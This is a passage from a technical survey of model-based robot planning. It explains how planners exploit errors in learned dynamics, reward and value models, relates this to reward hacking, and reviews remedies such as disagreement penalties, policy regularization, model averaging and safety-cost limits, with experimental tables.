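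| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, with three times as long to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models planned better for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. Extra time helped that model a great deal but did little for the other two, which usually moved past the goal rather than approaching it too slowly. After 50 steps, those two finished an average of 117 and 123 units from the goal, farther than an agent taking random actions (111 units), while the least accurate model finished 41 units away.

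The planner simulated five blocks of five actions, or 25 steps, so the nearer goals lay right at the end of its rollout and the farther ones far beyond it. Alrasheed and colleagues created the same mismatch with the exact simulator and saw a similar fall in success. The released model's results also closely match those that Sommer and Schilling measured at the same two distances.

Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the search to favor some actions more clearly, so that it settles on extreme ones. A score based on distance at the end of the rollout would not penalize extreme actions until the goal came within range. Singh did not test this explanation, and there are others. The two accurate models used three past frames as input, while the early model used one. Each model also had its own encoder, so the latent distances changed along with the dynamics. Each result comes from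 50 episodes, with one training run per model.

The experiment therefore doesn't isolate dynamics error, and it can't measure reward error because it has no learned reward. Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would have given the best of the three models for near goals, but one of the two poor ones for distant goals.

### A wrong goal at two horizons

None of these studies trained reward models of different accuracy and ran each at several horizons. The closest evidence is a pair of results from Alrasheed and colleagues. In their main test, the goal image showed the finished task in the same episode. In the other test, the image came from a different episode of the same task, in which the objects could be in different places. This can make the score wrong, because the image may show objects in the wrong positions for the current episode. Everything else stayed the same, including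 the number of candidates.

| Goal image | Five-step rollout | Thirty-step rollout | Gain from the longer rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same episode | 30.3% | 51.6% | 21.3 points |
| Another episode | 24.7% | 32.2% | 7.5 points |
| Cost of the wrong image | 5.6 points | 19.4 points | |

The longer rollout improved average performance even with the wrong image, but the wrong image lowered performance by more than three times as many points at thirty steps as at five. One would expect this if a longer horizon makes the robot's actions follow its score more closely. An error in the goal's location has less effect on a planner whose rollouts end before the goal. With the wrong image, the longer rollout improved results on seven of the sixteen tasks and worsened them on five.

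Part of the difference may arise because a planner that succeeds only 30% of the time has fewer successes to lose. But the long-horizon planner also lost a larger share of its successes when given the wrong image, 38% against 19%. Each percentage comes from 320 episodes, so chance probably doesn't explain the pattern, although there were only sixteen tasks. A misplaced goal is only one kind of reward error. It affects every candidate plan from the first step, whereas the false reward on the rail affects only the plans that reach it.

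Existing methods could test this directly. A researcher could use the exact simulator to predict states, train several reward models to different levels of accuracy, and plan with each one at horizons from 1 to 20 or more. They could run each combination with no terminal value, with one trained on true rewards, and with one trained on the learned reward. Comparing the results would show whether the source of the terminal value matters as much as the derivation implies. Repeating the experiment with learned dynamics would then show how much of the performance loss at long horizons comes from the reward model and how much comes from errors in the predicted states.

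## How planners exploit model errors, and what restrains them

A learned model can be right on average and still mislead a planner, because the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which tends to be one the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 512 equally good candidates, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest score will exceed the plan's true value by about $3\sigma$ on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. With 10,000 candidates, the excess grows only to about $3.9\sigma$.

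This does not hurt the robot's performance if the candidates are equally good. But if their true returns also differ, the planner gives up some true return in exchange for a favourable error. The table shows the results for 512 candidates whose true returns also follow a bell-shaped distribution. True returns are relative to the average candidate.

| Spread of true returns | Spread of errors | Excess in the winner's score | Winner's true return | Best true return available |
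|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the planner predicts a return 9.6 points above average and the robot gets 1.0.

Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar plans, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 500 of the 512 candidates resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other 12 are unlike anything in the data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all the candidates are equally good, the planner picks one of the 12 more than 99% of the time. Even if each unfamiliar plan is 1 point worse, the planner still picks one of them about 70% of the time.

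These calculations treat errors as independent, but similar plans usually have similar errors. The cross-entropy method and MPPI draw new samples near the plans that scored well. If the models overrate a group of similar plans, later rounds search that group more closely.

The planner compares only total scores, so its choice doesn't depend on which model made the mistake. Suppose a plan is worth 4 points but scores 6. The reward model may have overrated the first step by 2 points, or the dynamics model may have predicted a slide that earns 2 points too many. Or the value network may have overrated the state after three steps by 2.74 points, which a discount factor of 0.9 per step reduces to 2. The source matters only to engineers correcting the error, who need different data for each model.

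### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of exploitation for errors in the dynamics. Let $J_{T}(\pi)$ be the return of a policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its return under the learned dynamics $\hat T$, with the same reward in both. The pair of models is *exploitable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

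$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

If a gentle push is actually worth 5 and a hard push 3, a planner whose model predicts 8 and 6 still chooses the gentle push, because the model overestimates both by the same amount. If the model instead predicts 5 and 6, it overestimates only the hard push, and the planner chooses that push even though it is worth less.

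By the main theorem, such reversals are almost unavoidable. A reversed pair exists if the set of policies contains some policy and all slight variations of its action probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the same order and models under which every policy earns the same return. Limiting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the reversals.

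The proof compares how the two returns change as the policy changes. Suppose making a hard push slightly more likely adds 2 units to the true return and 1 to the predicted return, while making a sideways move slightly more likely adds 1 to the true return and 2 to the predicted return. Increasing the probability of the hard push and decreasing that of the sideways move by the same amount then raises the true return by 1 and lowers the predicted return by 1, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. This argument fails only if the two returns always rise fastest in exactly the same direction, and the theorem shows that the two models then rank every policy alike.

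The theorem implies that a better dynamics model won't remove every reversal unless it ranks all policies correctly. It doesn't establish how much a reversal hurts performance or whether a planner will find it. The two policies might differ by a thousandth of a point.

### Exploitation and reward hacking

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined *reward hacking* in the same way, with two reward functions in place of two dynamics models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any reversal that comes from wrong dynamics could also come from a wrong reward. For a reversed pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $F^{\pi}$ list how often $\pi$ takes each action in each state under the true dynamics, with later visits discounted. The new reward is

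$$R' = F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}.$$

It rewards the robot for doing what $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. Under this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by the sum of the squared differences in how often the two policies do each thing, which is always positive. The true reward still ranks $\pi$ higher, so the two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders, as the two dynamics models did. This reward reproduces only that reversal and may rank other policies differently from the learned dynamics.

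Some reward errors can't be reproduced by any dynamics error. Suppose a robot earns a point each time it presses a left button, but a faulty reward model gives the point for pressing the right button instead. The reward model reverses the ranking of "always press left" and "always press right". No dynamics error could do this, because the number of times each plan presses each button doesn't depend on what happens after a press. A remedy for dynamics errors may therefore leave some reward errors uncorrected.

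The two problems also differ when the planner can choose from only a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in this setting, every reward function apart from one degenerate case has a different, useful substitute that never reverses the ranking of two policies. The 2026 work gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for dynamics models. Giving the planner fewer policies reduces its opportunities to exploit errors, but doesn't guarantee that a wrong dynamics model will be harmless.

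### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the definition has a looser version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if each model prefers its own choice by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a total variation of at most $\delta$ between the learned and true dynamics, no such reversal exists when the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

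$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this *safe horizon* is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The largest return is then 11, so the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is about 9% of it. For an effective horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10, which is 10% of the largest return, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.001.

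The safe horizon limits how much weight the task gives to the distant future, so a planner can't satisfy it just by simulating fewer steps. The limit is tight in the worst case, but it applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions. It measures model error by total variation, so a constant error of 1 mm in a nearly deterministic motion again counts as $\delta = 1$, and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ falls to 2 steps.

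The theorem also doesn't account for errors in the reward model. If the reward model can be off by up to 0.05, the guarantee in the first example holds for about 8 steps instead of 11.

### Subtracting disagreement

A planner can avoid some overrated plans by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The usual method is to train several networks from different starting points and score every candidate with each of them. If $G_k$ is the score from network $k$, the planner maximizes

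$$\operatorname{mean}_k(G_k) - \beta\,\operatorname{std}_k(G_k).$$

The networks' predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. A larger $\beta$ makes the planner more cautious.

In the example with 12 unfamiliar plans, suppose the disagreement equals the standard deviation of each plan's error. The table shows how often an unfamiliar plan wins when those plans are really 1 point worse than the familiar ones, and when they are really 1 point better.

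| $\beta$ | Unfamiliar plans worse | Unfamiliar plans better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | over 99% |
| 1 | 15% | over 99% |
| 2 | 1% | 82% |
| 3 | under 1% | 24% |

A moderate penalty removes most of the bad choices with little downside. At $\beta = 3$, the planner also rejects the better plans about three quarters of the time. The right penalty depends on how often unfamiliar plans are good, which varies between tasks.

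Sikchi and colleagues use this penalty in LOOP when the robot has to learn from a fixed log and can't collect more data. They added planning to two existing methods that learn a policy and a value function from such a log. On a standard set of simulated walking tasks, the average score rose by 16% for the first method and 29% for the second. For one log of a hopping robot, adding planning to the first method raised the score from 65.7 to 85.8, but for a running cheetah the score rose only from 41.1 to 41.5. These comparisons measure the combined effect of planning and the penalty, not how much the penalty contributes.

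PL-MPC, a controller by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, penalizes only the terminal value. It measures the disagreement $u$ among its value networks at the end of each rollout and subtracts $\eta u$. The factor $\eta$ rises from near 0 to 0.5 as $u$ grows relative to recent values, so the penalty grows faster than $u$ does. For example, if $u$ has recently averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the planner subtracts 1.0 from the terminal value of a plan with $u = 4$ and 3.5 from that of a plan with $u = 8$.

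PL-MPC makes two other changes to TD-M(PC)², the variant of TD-MPC it builds on. It trains the value networks on targets that include several steps of reward, and trains the policy to imitate the planner's actions more closely when they came from high-scoring episodes. The researchers removed one change at a time on two simulated humanoid tasks, balancing and running over hurdles.

| Version | Balance, return | Balance, success | Hurdles, return | Hurdles, success |
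|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)² | 98 | 0% | 199 | 0% |
| PL-MPC | 387 | 19% | 466 | 19% |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 206 | 0% | 296 | 0% |
| Without the multi-step targets | 186 | 0% | 530 | 47% |
| Without the weighted imitation | 272 | 15% | 231 | 0% |

The penalty seems to help on both tasks, but each result averages only three training runs, and PL-MPC's returns had standard deviations of 255 and 200. PL-MPC also improved most on these two tasks, and it scored lower than TD-M(PC)² on five of the thirteen humanoid tasks. Boyalakuntla and colleagues warn that disagreement is a stand-in for uncertainty, not a calibrated measure of the value networks' error.

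### Staying close to a learned policy

Another way to avoid unfamiliar plans is to keep the search near a policy the robot has already learned. LOOP has a particular reason to do this, because its value network learns the returns of a policy while a planner chooses the robot's actions. If the two behave very differently, the log contains little evidence about the actions the policy would take, and errors in the value network build up. Sikchi and colleagues call this mismatch *actor divergence*.

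Their remedy, *Actor Regularized Control* (ARC), looks for the distribution over plans with the highest expected score, subject to a limit on how far it can move from a starting distribution $p_0$. The solution has the form

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(G(\tau)/\eta\big),$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the score of plan $\tau$ and $\eta$ sets how strongly scores count against the starting distribution. Suppose there are only two plans. The first has a starting probability of 0.9 and scores 5, and the second has a starting probability of 0.1 and scores 7. With $\eta = 1$, the second plan's probability rises to 45%. With $\eta = 0.5$ it rises to 86%, and with $\eta = 2$ only to 23%. A plan that starts out a thousand times less likely than another needs a lead of $6.9\eta$ points to draw level, so a small error in its score won't be enough.

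In practice, ARC draws its first samples partly from the policy and partly from the previous plan, shifted by one step. It then reweights and resamples them for a fixed number of rounds, as MPPI does. Limiting the rounds keeps the final plans near the first samples. When the robot learns from a fixed log, all the first samples come from the policy.

Sikchi and colleagues replaced ARC with the ordinary cross-entropy method on a simulated two-legged walker. The planner's actions moved further from the policy's, and the robot learned poorly. This supports their explanation, though it doesn't directly measure how much the planner was exploiting the model's errors.

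The drawback is that the planner depends on the quality of the policy. If the policy always pushes the block from where the gripper is, ARC is unlikely to find the plan that first moves the gripper sideways. The policy may also have learned to exploit errors in the value network, in which case staying close to the policy gives little protection. TD-M(PC)² instead trains the policy to stay near actions the planner has actually taken. The log then contains evidence about those actions, but the oldest were chosen when the planner was much worse.

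### Averaging over models and depths

In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) try to make the scores themselves more reliable. Their system builds on BMPC, the successor to TD-MPC2 that trains its policy to imitate the planner. It combines four dynamics networks with two value networks to compute eight scores for each plan, and the planner uses their average. Averaging four independent errors would halve the standard deviation, and with it the $3\sigma$ excess in the winner's score. The real reduction is smaller because networks trained on the same data share some of their errors.

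TD-MPC's reward model can learn to compensate for errors in its dynamics model. To keep this advantage, Evers and colleagues train one reward network and both value networks on the states predicted by all four dynamics networks.

The planner also averages over rollout depths. If $G_h$ is the score of a plan's first $h$ actions, with the terminal value added after step $h$, the planner maximizes

$$\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H} G_h .$$

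EfficientTDMPC uses $H = 6$. Suppose one plan scores 4 at each of the first five depths and 14 at the sixth, while another scores 6 at every depth. A planner that uses only the sixth score picks the first plan, but one that averages all six picks the second, by 6 to 5.67. The first step's reward enters all six scores but the sixth step's reward enters only one, so the average relies less on distant predictions. Averaging also gives less weight to a real benefit that appears only at the sixth step.

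### Measuring exploitation

Evers and colleagues measured how much a planner exploits errors in two kinds of score. Using partly trained systems for four tasks, they planned twice from each of 512 recorded states, once with a score from a single dynamics network and a single value network, and once with the average of all eight scores. They then gave each plan three ratings, one from each of these scores and one from running its three actions in the simulator and adding the learned terminal value. For each rating, they calculated how much higher the plan rated than the policy's own action from the same state.

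Plans chosen with the single score had far higher predicted scores than the policy's action. In the simulator, they did much worse than predicted, and often worse than the policy's action. Plans chosen with the average had a smaller predicted improvement, which was closer to the simulator's result. This is direct evidence that planners exploit errors in systems of this kind and that averaging reduces the problem. The test may miss errors in the value networks, because the simulator's rating uses the same networks for everything after the third step. The planner in the test also searched only 64 candidates per round, while the planner that controls the robot searches 512.

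### What EfficientTDMPC gains

On 42 simulated tasks, EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final overall score with 57% fewer steps of experience. Training took about as long, at 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions against BMPC's 45, because the researchers had reduced planning elsewhere.

It is less clear how much the averaging contributed. When Evers and colleagues gave BMPC two, four or eight dynamics networks and changed nothing else, a measure of performance over the whole of training improved by 10%, 22% and 33% respectively. Evers (2026) also tested the components one at a time in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis on the same system, and found no statistically clear gain from either the extra dynamics networks or the averaging over depths. The thesis used four tasks, and the paper used the same four plus a humanoid walking task, which may explain part of the difference. Both tests had only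 five to eight training runs per task.

### When pessimism helps

EfficientTDMPC also uses a disagreement penalty, but only when it trains the policy. BMPC trains its policy to imitate stored planner choices. These go out of date, so BMPC regularly replans from recorded states and replaces them, a step called *reanalyze*. The robot never executes the new plans, so it collects no data that would reveal their errors, and the policy can learn to repeat the planner's mistakes.

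During this step, EfficientTDMPC subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the uncertainty in the average score. This estimate is the standard deviation of the eight scores divided by $\sqrt 8$, which assumes the scores are independent. With the default $\beta = 10$, the penalty is about 3.5 times the standard deviation.

Evers tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 30 on three tasks. A moderate penalty clearly helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk, while larger penalties made a simulated dog run worse. The effect was mixed on a task where an arm reaches for a small target. In a later comparison of eight tasks, Evers and colleagues found that the penalty helped only on tasks where an episode can end early. They now use it only on those tasks, but say they have not yet shown that this rule works on other benchmarks.

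A likely explanation is that mistakes do more harm in tasks where a fall ends the episode. In those tasks, a robot that follows one overrated plan and falls loses all the reward it could still have earned. If the episode continues after a fall, the robot loses only a few steps and gains information about the plan it had misjudged. The humanoid crawling task fits this explanation. It belongs to the same benchmark as the walking task but doesn't end early, and the penalty didn't help there.

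### Evidence from real robots

Almost all of these results come from simulation. In 2023, Yunhai Feng and colleagues published an early test on a real arm, *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (FOWM). They trained a world model on data recorded on the robot, then let the robot collect more data by planning with that model. The planner balanced predicted return against the model's uncertainty, to keep the robot away from actions the recorded data didn't cover. They reported that a few more trials improved performance on both familiar and new tasks, even with limited recorded data.

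Boyalakuntla and colleagues compared PL-MPC with TD-M(PC)² on the KUKA arm's wrench task, using nuts of three sizes. In simulation, both controllers had trained only on the largest nut.

| Nut | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| 46 mm, used in training | 19 of 31 | 23 of 31 |
| 36 mm | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| 30 mm | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

PL-MPC did better with every nut, but only by one to four trials, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three rows. A simulated test with 200 episodes showed a clearer difference, with success rates of 81.0% and 67.5%. But that test also compared only one trained controller of each kind, and another training run could have turned out differently. The experiment tests all three of PL-MPC's changes together, so it can't show how much the disagreement penalty contributed. It shows that a planner with such a penalty can work on a real contact task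 without further training.

### Caution and curiosity

UBP2 adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas these planners subtract a penalty. The bonus suits a robot that is still learning, because trying an overrated plan produces the data that correct the plan's score. Once the robot has stopped learning, the penalty is more suitable, because new data no longer correct the score and the robot may repeat the mistake every time it reaches the same situation.

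Evers argues that the same planner should search hard enough to find model errors when it controls the robot during training, because new data will then correct them, but should avoid those errors when it produces examples for the policy to imitate. This could explain why cutting the search from 512 candidates to 64 during reanalyze slightly improved results on the humanoid tasks. The cut reduces the excess in the winning candidate's score from about $3.0\sigma$ to about $2.3\sigma$. The argument would also fit the finding that applying the penalty while controlling the robot as well brought no further improvement on four humanoid tasks.

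The argument for curiosity assumes that the robot can try a bad plan without serious damage. That is true of a simulated humanoid, which can fall thousands of times, but a real one may break. The argument also assumes that the log will contain the information needed to correct the error. It always does for a dynamics error, because the next observation shows where the block went. If the error is in a reward learned from people, the log shows only what the robot did, and someone still has to judge it. A robot that explores to improve its learned reward therefore also has to ask people new questions, as in UBP2.

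Evers also proposes a planner that decides how far ahead to look. For each candidate plan, it would compare the penalized scores at several depths and use the best, or a weighted mixture of depths. Suppose a plan's predicted return is 5.0 at one step, 5.8 at three and 6.5 at six, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 1$, the penalized scores are 4.8, 5.3 and 5.0, so the planner would look three steps ahead. In a trial from a single state, the planner favoured short rollouts in its first rounds and longer ones as its plans improved. Nobody has yet shown that choosing the depth this way improves performance. It gives the planner another way to select favourable errors, so the method depends heavily on accurate uncertainty estimates.

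### Errors that every network shares

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Suppose network $k$'s score is off by $b + e_k$, where $b$ is the same for every network and $e_k$ is specific to network $k$. Subtracting one network's score from another's cancels $b$, so the disagreement depends only on the $e_k$. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of the $e_k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

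The judges who watch the gripper from above can't see how hard it presses. If a push cracks the block, five reward networks trained on their choices might all overrate that push by 2 points and differ from one another by only 0.1. A planner with $\beta = 2$ would subtract 0.2 for this disagreement and still overrate the push by 1.8. Training fifty networks on the same choices would make no difference, because they would all learn the same mistake. The same would happen if the labels came from a vision-language model that reports success as soon as the robot picks up the can.

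Shared errors can also come from the design of the system. All eight scores in EfficientTDMPC use the same reward network. If that network overrates hard pushes, so do all eight scores, and they differ only as far as the predicted states do. All the networks also share one encoder, so every score lacks the information that the encoder drops. PL-MPC measures disagreement only among its value networks, so it would not detect uncertainty in the reward or the dynamics unless that uncertainty affected the value networks too. RENEW has a similar limit because it asks most of its questions about situations where several dynamics models disagree. If all of those models predict that the robot can pass through a wall, RENEW is unlikely to ask about that wall.

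Keeping plans close to a policy can help, depending on how the policy was trained. If the policy imitates people who never press hard enough to crack a block, the planner will rarely consider doing so, whatever the reward networks predict. But a policy trained on the same faulty reward will press hard too.

Otherwise, the planner needs information from a different source. Engineers could add a force sensor and set a force limit. Sikchi and colleagues' safe version of LOOP handles such a limit by predicting a separate safety cost with every dynamics model and rejecting any plan whose highest predicted cost exceeds the limit. In a simulated test with a small car that had to drive in a circle without leaving a marked area, it broke the limit less often during training than the other planners they tested. In the block example, a high reward could not outweigh the limit, so the faulty score for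 hard pushes would do less damage. The limit only protects against harm that someone has thought to measure, and the planner can still exploit the dynamics models if all of them underestimate the force.
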